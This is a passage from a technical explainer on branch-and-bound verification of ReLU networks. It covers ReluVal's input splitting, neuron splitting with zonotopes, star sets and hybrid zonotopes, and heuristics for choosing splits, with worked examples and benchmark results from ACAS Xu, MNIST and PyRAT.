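ReluVal follows the branch-and-bound loop and computes the bounds with symbolic intervals. If the bounds don't show whether the property holds on a box, it looks for a counterexample by running the network on a sample point, by default the midpoint. If that point satisfies the property, ReluVal splits the box in half along one input and repeats the procedure on both halves, up to a preset limit.

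In the running example, the output is ReLU(x1 − x2), and the task is to prove that it stays below 3. Cutting x1 alone at zero doesn't improve the overall range. For x1 in [0, 1], both a and b range over [−1, 2], so ReluVal still replaces their ReLUs with the constants 0 and 2, and the output range is still [−2, 4]. Cutting x2 at zero as well gives four quadrants with a combined range of [−1, 3], which isn't quite enough for a proof because the upper bound must be below 3. The table shows the loop through to the end, leaving out a shortcut described below.

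| x1 | x2 | Computed output range | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 4] | halve x1 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] | close |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 4] | halve x2 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | close |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 3] | halve x1 |
| [0, ½] | [−1, 0] | [−½, 2] | close |
| [½, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−½, 3] | halve x2 |
| [½, 1] | [−1, −½] | [½, 2½] | close |
| [½, 1] | [−½, 0] | [½, 1½] | close |

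The proof takes nine bound computations and ends with five closed boxes. Neuron a is still unstable in some of them because its input is zero along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0, and some axis-aligned boxes will always straddle that line, however small they are. The proof succeeds because a's range in those boxes is narrow enough that the remaining error is too small to prevent it.

The boxes don't depend on each other, so ReluVal can process them in parallel. Wang and colleagues found that some parts of the region needed much deeper splitting than others, which left most processor threads idle while a few finished. They added a procedure that finds the deeper parts and redistributes them among the threads.

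### Choosing which input to halve

How much a split helps depends on which input is split. In the steering example, with the distance x in [4, 6] and the angle of approach y in [1, 5], plain intervals bounded the steering angle by [0, 22]. Halving the range of y gives a combined bound of [2, 20], which proves that the steering angle never exceeds 20, while halving the range of x gives [1, 21], which is too loose to prove it.

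ReluVal estimates each input's influence from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. The gradient varies over a box, so ReluVal computes an interval that contains all its values. It works backwards from the output weights. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the neuron is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable. At each linear layer, it multiplies by the weights using interval arithmetic. ReluVal then scores each input by multiplying the largest absolute value in its gradient interval by the width of the input's own interval, and halves the interval of the input with the highest score. In the steering example, the output is x + 2y, so x scores 1 × 2 = 2 and y scores 2 × 4 = 8.

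The paper's pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval, whereas this formula uses the largest absolute value. With the pseudocode, an input with a gradient between −5 and −4 would get a negative score despite its strong influence. A bad choice of input would slow the verification, but the proof would still be sound.

ReluVal can also use the gradient intervals to avoid splitting some inputs. If the output's gradient with respect to an input never changes sign in a box, the output is monotone in that input and takes its extreme values at the ends of the input's interval. ReluVal can then replace the interval with its two end points.

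In the running example, this shortcut removes the need for splitting. Neurons p and q are stable, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 with respect to ReLU(a) and 1 with respect to ReLU(b). Since b is unstable, the gradient is in [0, 1] for x1 and in [−1, 0] for x2. The output therefore never falls as x1 rises and never rises as x2 rises. Running the network at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) gives 0 and 2, the exact minimum and maximum of the output. Wang and colleagues state the rule for gradients that are always positive or always negative, but it also works for a gradient that is sometimes zero, provided it never changes sign.

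### How many boxes a proof may need

Wang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, splitting the input region can make the range computed by plain interval arithmetic as accurate as desired.

1. If one box lies inside another, its computed output range lies inside the other's. Weighted sums and ReLUs both have this property, so whole networks do too.
2. For a box that consists of a single point, the computed range is exactly the network's output. Together with the first premise, this means that the computed range for any box contains all its true outputs.
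3. The computed range is at most L times as wide as the box, for some constant L. The width of a box, w(X), is here the length of its longest side. A ReLU never widens an interval, and a weighted sum widens it by at most the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying together the largest such sum from each layer gives a valid L.

Now cut every input's interval into N equal pieces and bound every combination of pieces. Each small box has a computed range at most L·w(X)/N wide, and this range contains at least one true output. Its upper end can therefore exceed the true maximum over the whole region by at most L·w(X)/N, and the same holds for the lower end and the minimum. The combined range is then at most

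2L·w(X)/N

wider than the true range, and this excess shrinks to zero as N grows. ReluVal's symbolic bounds always lie inside the plain ones, so the guarantee covers them as well.

N is the number of pieces per input, so a network with d inputs needs N^d boxes to cover the region. The paper's formula combines only N boxes, pairing the first piece of each input with the first pieces of the others, the second with the second, and so on. These boxes lie along a diagonal and leave the rest of the region uncovered. In the running example with N = 2, they would be the two quadrants in which x1 and x2 have the same sign. ReluVal bounds the output by [0, 1] on both, but the network outputs 2 at (1, −1), outside both boxes.

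The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are split. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can process. Cutting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image just once gives 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236, which is too many to process.

ReluVal often needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it stops splitting wherever the bounds are good enough. For the running example, L is 8 and the true maximum is 1 below the limit, so the theorem guarantees a proof with 17 pieces per input, or 289 boxes, but ReluVal needed only five. Stopping early helps much less with images. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights. Halving one pixel's interval narrows the neuron's range by 1 part in 1,568, so a verifier must split many pixels before the range changes much.

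L can also be large even when the network's output changes little with its input, because L describes the interval calculation. The theorem therefore may not guarantee the fast convergence that Wang and colleagues expect on such networks. For example, a layer can compute ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which equals x for positive x. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic makes a narrow interval around 1 three times as wide. Ten such layers still compute x, but L is at least 3^10 = 59,049. Symbolic intervals are exact in this case because every neuron is stable, but they can lose the dependence in the same way at unstable neurons, and the theorem gives no better constant for symbolic intervals.

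The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ReluVal will decide every property. If the output satisfies the property by some margin, a large enough N makes the error smaller than that margin. If the margin is zero, the loop may never end. In the running example, the claim that the output never exceeds 2 is true, but the output equals 2 at (1, −1). In a small box with side h at that corner, a ranges over [−h, h], so ReluVal's upper bound is 2 + h. Without the monotonicity shortcut, ReluVal would halve the box forever. It would also fail to refute the claim that the output stays strictly below 2, because the only counterexample is that corner, which is never the midpoint of a box.

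Zero margins are common in control problems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to prove that a controller steers a system to a target state. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. It cannot fall at the target, so the condition has no margin there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in their sample code, or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The second option gives a slightly weaker result, because it proves that the system enters a small region around the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target.

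### ReluVal's results in 2018

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on 15 ACAS Xu properties, the ten from Katz and colleagues and five new ones. ReluVal was faster on all of them, by factors from about 1 to 24,580. The table shows four of the properties and the total. Reluplex reached its time limit on some properties, so several of its times are lower bounds.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Ratio |
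|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | more than 443,561 | 14,603 | more than 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | more than 86,400 | 9,240 | more than 9 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 24,580 |
| all 15 | | more than 1,513,000 | 177,844 | more than 8.5 |

Property 1 concerns a distant, slower intruder. Reluplex had timed out on it for four networks, but ReluVal finished it for all 45 in about four hours.

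The paper claims an average speed-up of 200 times without explaining how it calculates the average. The ratio of the total times is at least 8.5, the median of the fifteen individual ratios is 107, and their mean is about 2,300, mostly because of property 12. The ratio of the totals depends heavily on property 2, which took two thirds of ReluVal's time and on which ReluVal was barely faster. Part of ReluVal's lead may come from running on many processor cores, since solvers like Reluplex are hard to parallelise.

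Wang and colleagues also measured how much each part of ReluVal contributed. The depth in the following table is the number of successive halvings.

| Technique | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| choosing inputs by influence | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| monotonicity shortcut | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

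Each extra level of halving can double the number of boxes, so a modest reduction in depth can save a lot of time. Removing five levels from a full tree, for instance, removes about 97% of its boxes. This is why ReluVal benefits so much from tighter bounds.

Input splitting can also show where a property fails. In one test, Wang and colleagues varied only the distance to the intruder, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and checked whether the network always advised "strong right". ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces. It proved the property for distances up to 6,402.36 feet and found violations throughout the rest of the range, down to its smallest piece size. A designer could use this result to restrict the network to the safe distances.

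The test on images was less successful. Wang and colleagues used an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs and an accuracy of 98.28%. Of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved 956 robust at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2. The share it could prove robust fell quickly towards zero at larger radii, and timeouts became more common. The paper doesn't report how many of the proofs needed splitting, and at such small radii the first bound may often have been enough.

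The paper's introduction gives a different figure, that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images for radii up to 5. The 5,000 cases are probably pairs of an image and a radius, because the evaluation describes 1,000 images at five radii. If so, 39.4% is 1,970 proofs. Radii 1 and 2 account for 1,677 of them, which leaves 293 for radii 3, 4 and 5 together.

### Where input splitting is still used

In tests of PyRAT, the best way of splitting depended on the number of inputs. Lemesle and colleagues ran it on four sets of problems: a small network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms, a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN, ACAS Xu, and an image classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the number of properties that PyRAT proved or refuted with constrained zonotopes.

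| Problem set | Inputs | Properties | No splitting | Input splitting | Neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mooring lines | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 55 | 185 | 125 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 44 |

On ACAS Xu, input splitting left one property undecided and took 2,921 seconds in total, while neuron splitting left 61 undecided and took 11,022 seconds. The LinearizeNN networks have only four inputs but up to about 500 unstable neurons, so there are far fewer inputs to split than neurons. On CIFAR-100, input splitting used more than two hours of computation without deciding any additional properties. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as intractable for image classification because the number of cases can grow exponentially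 with the number of inputs.

PyRAT chooses which inputs to split with ReCIPH, a heuristic similar to ReluVal's. It multiplies the width of each input's interval by the input's influence on the property, but takes that influence from the zonotope's already computed weights instead of calculating gradients separately. α,β-CROWN has a similar rule that uses the coefficients of its linear lower bound. Li and colleagues often prefer this to halving the widest interval, though they note that it doesn't always help. None of these scores measures how many neurons a split would make stable.

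Verifiers that split inputs also have to balance precision against speed. On one mooring-line property, PyRAT analysed 10,113 boxes with ordinary zonotopes and 2,967 with constrained ones. But each box took about five times as long to analyse with constrained zonotopes. Over all four properties, ordinary zonotopes were faster, taking 95 seconds compared with 140. On the harder ACAS Xu properties, constrained zonotopes were faster overall.

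Several tools still split inputs, according to their developers' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits neurons in larger ReLU networks. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons together. α,β-CROWN added a method that removes parts of a box where the property already holds. Its developers report that this more than halved both the number of subproblems and the running time when they verified Lyapunov functions.

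Input splitting suits control networks because they often have only a few inputs, such as positions and speeds. It is more practical than it was in 2018 because α,β-CROWN can use graphics processors to bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. But the number of inputs grows when the verifier checks a system over many time steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the starting state and the disturbance at every step as inputs to one large computation. A system with four state variables and a disturbance in each would have 84 inputs after 20 steps. The paper's algorithm, CLIPPER, can therefore split the system's state at intermediate steps and the controller's neurons as well as the inputs.

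*BernBRS* (2026), a method for finding which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, chooses between splitting inputs and splitting neurons as it runs. It estimates how much each split would tighten the result. If the best split is on an input, the method halves that input's interval. Otherwise, it splits a group of neurons together.

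## Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Halving one pixel's interval hardly narrows the range of a neuron that adds up hundreds of pixels. In neuron splitting, the verifier instead picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once for the network inputs that make the ReLU's input negative and once for those that make it positive. In the running example, splitting on the sign of b = x1 − x2 cuts the square of inputs along the diagonal x1 = x2, so the cut involves both inputs. In an image classifier, a single cut can involve hundreds of pixels.

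### Why fixing the signs is exact

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, so no neuron needs a relaxation. Those inputs form a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the exact output range over it.

Neuron splitting therefore ends after a finite number of steps, whereas ReluVal could halve boxes forever when a property held with no margin. Lemesle and colleagues call PyRAT complete for ReLU networks for this reason. The argument fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because each part of a cut curve is still curved, so no finite number of cuts makes the analysis exact. α,β-CROWN still splits such functions, as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

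Some of the 2^k sign combinations of k unstable neurons may be impossible, and with few inputs most of them are. Each first-layer neuron changes sign along a flat boundary, and k flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k. For the 50 first-layer neurons of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, that is 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2^50 or about 10^15 combinations. An image with 784 pixels offers no such protection, because up to 784 neurons can take every combination of signs. Later layers divide each piece further.

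Most proofs need only a fraction of the possible cases, because the verifier stops splitting a case once its bounds are tight enough to prove the property. PyRAT's mooring-line network has 75 hidden neurons, and at least 45 of them (60%) were unstable on each of the four properties tested. Forty-five unstable neurons allow more than 10^13 combinations of signs, but PyRAT proved each property with between 253 and 1,067 analyses.

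### A split without its constraint

Suppose we want to prove that the output of the running example stays above −½. The true range is [0, 2], but DeepZ's zonotope gives [−1, 2], which is too loose to prove this. All of the error comes from b, so b is the right neuron to split.

If b is negative, ReLU(b) is 0, p equals q, and the output is 0. If b is positive, ReLU(b) is b and the output is x1 − x2, or ε₁ − ε₂ in noise terms. In a plain zonotope, both noise terms still range over all of [−1, 1], so the computed output range for this case is [−2, 2]. The lower bound comes from the input (−1, 1), which this case should exclude because b is −2 there.

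| Treatment of b | Range for b ≥ 0 | Range for b ≤ 0 | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | – | – | [−1, 2] |
| split, constraint discarded | [−2, 2] | [0, 0] | [−2, 2] |
| split, constraint kept | [0, 2] | [0, 0] | [0, 2] |

Discarding the constraint is sound, since it only adds inputs to the case, but it gives worse bounds than not splitting. DeepZ's strip follows the ReLU at a slope of ½ over the whole range, while the line ReLU(b) = b is exact for positive b but badly wrong for negative b. The verifier could keep the better of the old and new bounds, but it would then do twice the work to get the original [−1, 2]. Splitting on a as well would not help, because ReLU(a) already cancels.

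Half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, whereas half a box is still a box. The pair (a, b) lies in a square with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and the half with positive b is a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is not a zonotope because it isn't symmetric about a centre. The smallest zonotopes containing it have an area of 8, which is twice the triangle's area and the same as the original square's.

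### Cutting and rejoining zonotopes

Gehr and colleagues published the zonotope verifier AI2 in 2018. At each ReLU, it intersects the zonotope with the two half-spaces where the neuron's input is negative and non-negative, encloses each part in a new zonotope, sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, and joins the two results into one zonotope. This keeps the number of zonotopes constant, but both the intersection and the join can add error.

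In the example, the rectangle with a in [−2, 2] and b in [0, 2] is one of the smallest zonotopes around the triangle. It gives the exact output range, [0, 2], but loses the relation between a and b. It therefore allows both to equal 2 together, which raises the bound on p from 6 to 7, the same value that plain intervals give.

AI2 can also delay the join by keeping several zonotopes, up to a chosen limit. Where a single enclosure of all the parts would be loose, each part then keeps its own tighter one, but the computation grows with the number of parts. Because the limit is fixed in advance, AI2 may still be unable to decide a hard property.

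### Neurify's linear programs

Neurify bounds the neurons with symbolic linear relaxation and passes the constraints from its splits to a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues call the procedure directed constraint refinement. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower equation for the score of the right label and an upper equation for the score of another label.
2. Ask the solver for an input in the region where the lower equation is below the upper one. If there is none, the right label always wins against that other label.
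3. If the solver returns an input, run the real network on it. If the network gives a wrong answer there, the input is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron, recompute the equations for each sign of its input, and repeat the query twice, with the constraint "input at most 0" in one query and "input above 0" in the other.

For a first-layer neuron the constraint is exact, because the neuron's input is a linear function of the network's inputs. A deeper neuron has different lower and upper equations, and Wang and colleagues write a single equation only for simplicity. A sound version can require the upper equation to be positive in the positive case, because it must be positive whenever the neuron's input is, and the lower equation to be negative in the negative case for the same reason. These constraints allow some network inputs that belong to the other case, until splits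 in earlier layers make the two equations equal.

On the running example, Neurify starts with the lower equation (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 for the output, whose minimum is −2. The solver may return (−1, 1), but the network outputs 0 there, so this point is not a counterexample. Splitting on b changes the lower equation to x1 − x2 − 1 for positive b and to −1 for negative b. The minimum is −1 in both cases, even with the constraint on b's sign, so Neurify must also split on a, and the four resulting cases give the exact range. A zonotope that keeps the constraint needs only the split on b. Neurify needs the extra split because it replaces ReLU(a) with different lines in p and q.

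Wang and colleagues tested how much splitting helps on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. They used 100 images and eight radii, and counted the cases Neurify left undecided.

| Radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided without splitting | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
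| Undecided with neuron splitting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 90 | 80 | 45 |

At radius 5, splitting reduced the undecided cases from 58 to 12. At radius 10, it reduced them only from 100 to 90, probably because many more neurons were unstable and each was approximated less exactly. The paper's gain of 18.88 percentage points is an average over the eight radii, and two thirds of it comes from radii 5 and 25.

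The number of undecided cases probably falls from 90 at radius 10 to 45 at radius 25 because counterexamples become more common as the radius grows, so an input that the solver returns is more likely to be a real counterexample. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for a similar pattern on their fully connected networks. Splitting helps because every new case produces another input to try. Better proofs are unlikely to explain the fall, since any image that is robust at radius 25 is also robust at radius 10, and proofs only get harder as the region grows.

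A summary table in the paper lists 91 proofs, 476 counterexamples and 233 undecided cases among the same 800. Neurify decided 482 of the 500 cases at radii 1 to 5 and 85 cases at radii 10 to 25. Even if all 85 were counterexamples, the other 391 counterexamples would have to be at radii 1 to 5. That would be surprising, because ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust at radius 1 on another MNIST network. The numbers of proofs and counterexamples may be swapped in the table. With 476 proofs and 91 counterexamples, all 85 cases decided at radii 10 to 25 could be counterexamples.

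Wang and colleagues compared neuron splitting with input splitting on three fully connected MNIST networks, with radii up to 10 and a ten-minute limit. They put Neurify's bounds into ReluVal, so that the two programs differed mainly in how they split. They report that neuron splitting decided up to 65% more cases on average, but don't make clear whether the baseline is the improved ReluVal or the original. On the 15 ACAS Xu properties, Neurify's times add up to 19,301 seconds, about a ninth of ReluVal's 177,844. They attribute that speedup to tighter bounds, so it is little evidence about neuron splitting on networks with few inputs.

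### Star sets in nnenum and NNV

A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients range over a polytope instead of a box. Cutting a star set where a neuron's input is zero adds one linear inequality to the polytope for each half. As Liu and colleagues note in their survey, both halves are also star sets, so a verifier can cut any number of times without having to enclose the halves in larger sets.

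In the running example, the star set for positive b consists of the points (x1, x2) in the square with x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The output on this set is x1 − x2, and a linear program finds its exact range, [0, 2]. If the verifier also splits on a, it gets the exact range of p. Where a and b are both positive, p is 2·x1 + 3, which is at most 5.

Star sets take more computation than zonotopes because the verifier can no longer find a neuron's range by adding absolute values. It has to solve one linear program for the minimum and another for the maximum, and may have to repeat this for each neuron in each case. Zonotope bounds are quick to compute and can avoid much of that work. If a zonotope that contains the star set shows that a neuron is stable, the verifier doesn't need the exact range and skips both programs. For positive b, a zonotope without the constraint bounds p by [1, 6], which is wider than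 the exact range but still proves that p's ReLU is always on.

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, combines star sets with several coarser descriptions. Goubault and colleagues describe it as a mixture of zonotopes, star sets and case splitting. Its developers state that the coarser levels make it faster without giving up completeness, since it can fall back on exact star sets when the approximation is inconclusive.

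NNV, from Vanderbilt University, goes through similar stages. According to Ladner and colleagues, in the 2026 competition it first ran the network on a fixed number of samples to look for counterexamples. If it found none, it computed a loose star-set enclosure, then a tighter one with zonotopes as a filter, and finally the exact sets where possible.

An exact analysis can also return every counterexample. For example, the claim that the output of the running example stays below 1½ is false. In the case with positive b, the violations are the inputs with x1 − x2 ≥ 1½, which form a small triangle at the corner (1, −1). Each remaining case has a linear output, so its violations form a polytope, and NNV can construct and plot the complete set.

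### Constrained zonotopes and multipliers

A constrained zonotope also restricts its noise terms by linear inequalities, so it can describe the same sets as a star set. PyRAT uses these constraints even before it splits. At each unstable neuron, it keeps DeepZ's rule and adds two inequalities, which require the ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least its input. This reduces DeepZ's parallelogram to Ehlers's triangle.

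The extra inequalities solve the running example without any split. The zonotope has the same expression, ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄, for the output and for ReLU(b), so the inequality ReLU(b) ≥ 0 raises the output's lower bound from −1 to the exact value, 0. When PyRAT splits a neuron, it replaces the ReLU's output with either 0 or the ReLU's input, and adds the sign of the input as a constraint.

Lemesle and colleagues find ranges with multipliers, because general solvers become slow on large networks. Suppose the affine form is β + Σⱼ αⱼεⱼ and each constraint k requires Σⱼ Aₖⱼεⱼ + bₖ ≥ 0. Multiply each constraint by a number λₖ ≥ 0 and subtract it from the affine form. Inside the constrained set this subtracts something that is never negative, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole box is a valid lower bound:

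β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound lower bound, and the best ones give the exact minimum over the constrained set. PyRAT can search for the best ones by gradient ascent and stop once the bound is good enough.

For positive b in the running example, both the output and the constraint are ε₁ − ε₂. With multiplier λ, the expression becomes (1 − λ)(ε₁ − ε₂), whose minimum is −2·|1 − λ|. Setting λ = 0 gives −2, the bound without the constraint. The bound improves to −1 at λ = ½ and to the exact value, 0, at λ = 1, then worsens for larger λ.

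β-CROWN applies the same idea to backward linear bounds. Akinwande and colleagues explain that an ordinary backward pass cannot use a split's constraint because it bounds each neuron independently. β-CROWN adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each constraint, which changes the neuron's coefficient when the pass reaches it. In the example, the pass arrives at b with coefficient 1, subtracts β, and continues with (1 − β)(x1 − x2). The bounds are the same as the zonotope's for λ = β. The method needs only the operations of an ordinary pass plus a gradient search, so α,β-CROWN can run it on a graphics processor for many cases at once.

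Multipliers can also show that a combination of signs is impossible. If one constraint requires b ≥ 0 and another requires −b − 1 ≥ 0, no input satisfies both. Subtracting λ times each left-hand side from the expression being bounded gives that expression plus λ, so the lower bound rises without limit as λ grows, and the verifier can rule out the case. A method that discards the constraints would keep analysing it.

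The following table shows how many properties PyRAT proved in its four test sets, excluding those it refuted with counterexamples. The last column covers hybrid zonotopes, which put all the cases into one set.

| Problem set | Properties | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | Constrained, with neuron splitting | Hybrid zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mooring lines | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 3 | 10 | 19 | 11 |
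| ACAS Xu | 186 | 4 | 42 | 83 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, the constraints alone raised the number of proofs from 4 to 42, and the total time for the 186 properties rose from 27 to 137 seconds. Adding neuron splitting roughly doubled that number of proofs but took about three hours. On the mooring lines, PyRAT needed 2,300 analyses across the four properties with neuron splitting and 4,576 with input splitting, using the same constrained zonotopes in both cases. Neuron splitting needed fewer analyses on three of the four properties.

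### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope represents all the cases in a single set. Besides ordinary noise terms, it has binary terms, each equal to −1 or 1. With m binary terms, it is the union of 2^m constrained zonotopes.

One binary term δ is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. For an input b between −2 and 2, an output y equals ReLU(b) if and only if some δ satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ b, y ≤ 1 + δ and y ≤ b + 1 − δ.

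If δ is −1, the third inequality makes y equal 0, and b must then be negative or zero. If δ is 1, the second and fourth make y equal b. PyRAT's form uses equations instead of inequalities, and each ReLU adds one binary term, four ordinary terms and three equations.

The description of the set therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, even though it represents exponentially many cases. To compute a range, however, the verifier has to solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only discrete values. The solver splits into cases internally, which brings back the exponential work.

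With this method, PyRAT proved all four properties of the mooring-line network in 6.3 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for its own neuron splitting. On larger networks, the solver ran out of time before it could find the range of the exact description. Hybrid zonotopes proved fewer ACAS Xu properties than constrained zonotopes did without any splitting, and they timed out on every CIFAR-100 property.

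A compromise is to limit the number of binary terms. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that feed their state back into themselves at every time step, so the number of ReLUs to encode grows with each step. They rank the unstable neurons of all layers by the area of Ehlers's triangle and relax some of them to stay within a chosen cap. The reachable sets are exact if the cap is high enough.

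Jordan and colleagues treat only small groups of neurons exactly. They prove that minimizing a weighted sum of neurons and their ReLUs over a zonotope is NP-hard, even for a single layer. The problem is easy for two neurons, because the minimum must lie at a corner of the zonotope, at a point where its edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has at most 2m corners, and finding them all takes time proportional to m·log m.

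In the running example, checking the square's four corners and the origin shows that ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) lies between 0 and 2, which gives the exact range of p, [3, 5]. When the verifier handles k neurons in pairs, it checks 2k combinations of signs instead of 2^k, but it ignores how one pair depends on another.

### Shrinking the region with the constraints

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes how CORA keeps ordinary zonotopes and uses constraints to reduce the range of each noise term. If the output zonotope overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier only needs to keep checking the inputs that could lead to the overlap. The output and the inputs share noise terms, so the verifier can translate the overlap into limits on the inputs.

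In the running example, a violation requires an output of at most −½. Written in noise terms, this is

½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄ ≤ −½, or ε₁ ≤ −2 + ε₂ − ε₄.

Since ε₂ is at most 1 and ε₄ is at least −1, ε₁ must be at most 0. Similarly, ε₂ must be at least 0. Any violation therefore has x1 in [−1, 0] and x2 in [0, 1], a quarter of the original region. On this smaller box b never exceeds 0, so its ReLU is stable and the output is exactly 0, which completes the proof without splitting.

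CORA also uses the same overlap to look for counterexamples. It finds a point on the overlap's boundary, reads off the noise terms that produce it, and runs the network on the corresponding input. If the property is still neither proved nor refuted, CORA splits the set and shrinks the parts. The competition version splits inputs and neurons at the same time and processes many sets together on a graphics processor.

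Limits on individual noise terms cannot represent every constraint. The condition b ≥ 0 means ε₁ ≥ ε₂, but each term can still take any value from −1 to 1, so the verifier would gain nothing from this condition alone. A neuron that computes x1 + x2 − 1 allows tighter limits, because its input is positive only if both x1 and x2 are at least 0.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, add both kinds of tightening to branch and bound with backward linear bounds. Their method uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input box that the verifier has already proved safe or that don't belong to the current case. It also uses the constraints to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons directly, which can make some neurons stable. They report up to 96% fewer subproblems, but this is their best result and shouldn't be expected on a typical problem.

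### Choosing the neuron

Splitting on an unhelpful neuron doubles the number of cases in which the verifier must make the useful split. In the running example, splitting the zonotope on a leaves the output range at [−1, 2] in both cases, so the verifier has to split on b twice. After splitting on m unhelpful neurons, it would have to make the useful split in each of 2^m cases.

Neurify splits the neuron with the largest output gradient, computed backwards as in ReluVal. This correctly puts b before a in the running example, since the gradient with respect to a is zero. But the gradient doesn't reflect the size of the error at the neuron, and it describes the true network rather than the verifier's approximation. Neurify's bounds lose precision at a even though the gradient there is zero.

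An alternative is to estimate the error each neuron adds to the output, which for a zonotope is μ|d| from the width formula. The three neurons in this table are invented to show how much the rules can differ.

| Neuron | Range of its input | Coefficient at the output | Area of the triangle | Error term at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−0.1, 10] | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| B | [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
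| C | [−1, 10] | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |

Ranking neurons by gradient puts A first, although A is almost always on and so causes little error. Ranking by the triangle's area puts C first, although C hardly affects the output, while ranking by the error estimate puts B first. PyRAT also uses an error estimate. It multiplies the neuron's influence on the output, taken from the weight of its noise term, by an estimate of how much the neuron would change if its sign were fixed.

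These scores measure each neuron separately, but splitting on one neuron can also fix the signs of others. Suppose a later neuron computes r = ReLU(b) − 1 and the output is ReLU(r). If b lies in [−2, 2], then r lies in [−1, 1], so both neurons are unstable. If the verifier splits on b first, r is always −1 when b is negative but remains unstable when b is positive. The verifier then has to split the positive case on r, which gives three cases in total.

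Splitting on r first requires only two cases. When r is negative, the output is 0 for any b. When r is positive, DeepZ's rule for b gives ½b + ½ + ½ε − 1 ≥ 0, so b is at least 1 − ε. The constraint on the later neuron r therefore makes the earlier neuron b stable, because b cannot be negative.

Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT's score misses indirect effects on later layers and on other neurons in the same layer. Henriksen and Lomuscio designed a later heuristic, DeepSplit, to account for them. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses counterexamples to guide the choice of neuron. A false counterexample is informative because it satisfies the relaxed network but not the real one, so at least one neuron's relaxed value must differ from its true value there.

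Verifiers can also reuse what they found in cases they have closed. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique called conflict-driven clause learning from programs that solve logical formulas. A verifier using this technique records each combination of signs it finds to be impossible and avoids that combination in other cases. In the example with r, it could record that r is never positive when b is negative, and use this in every other case that fixes either sign.

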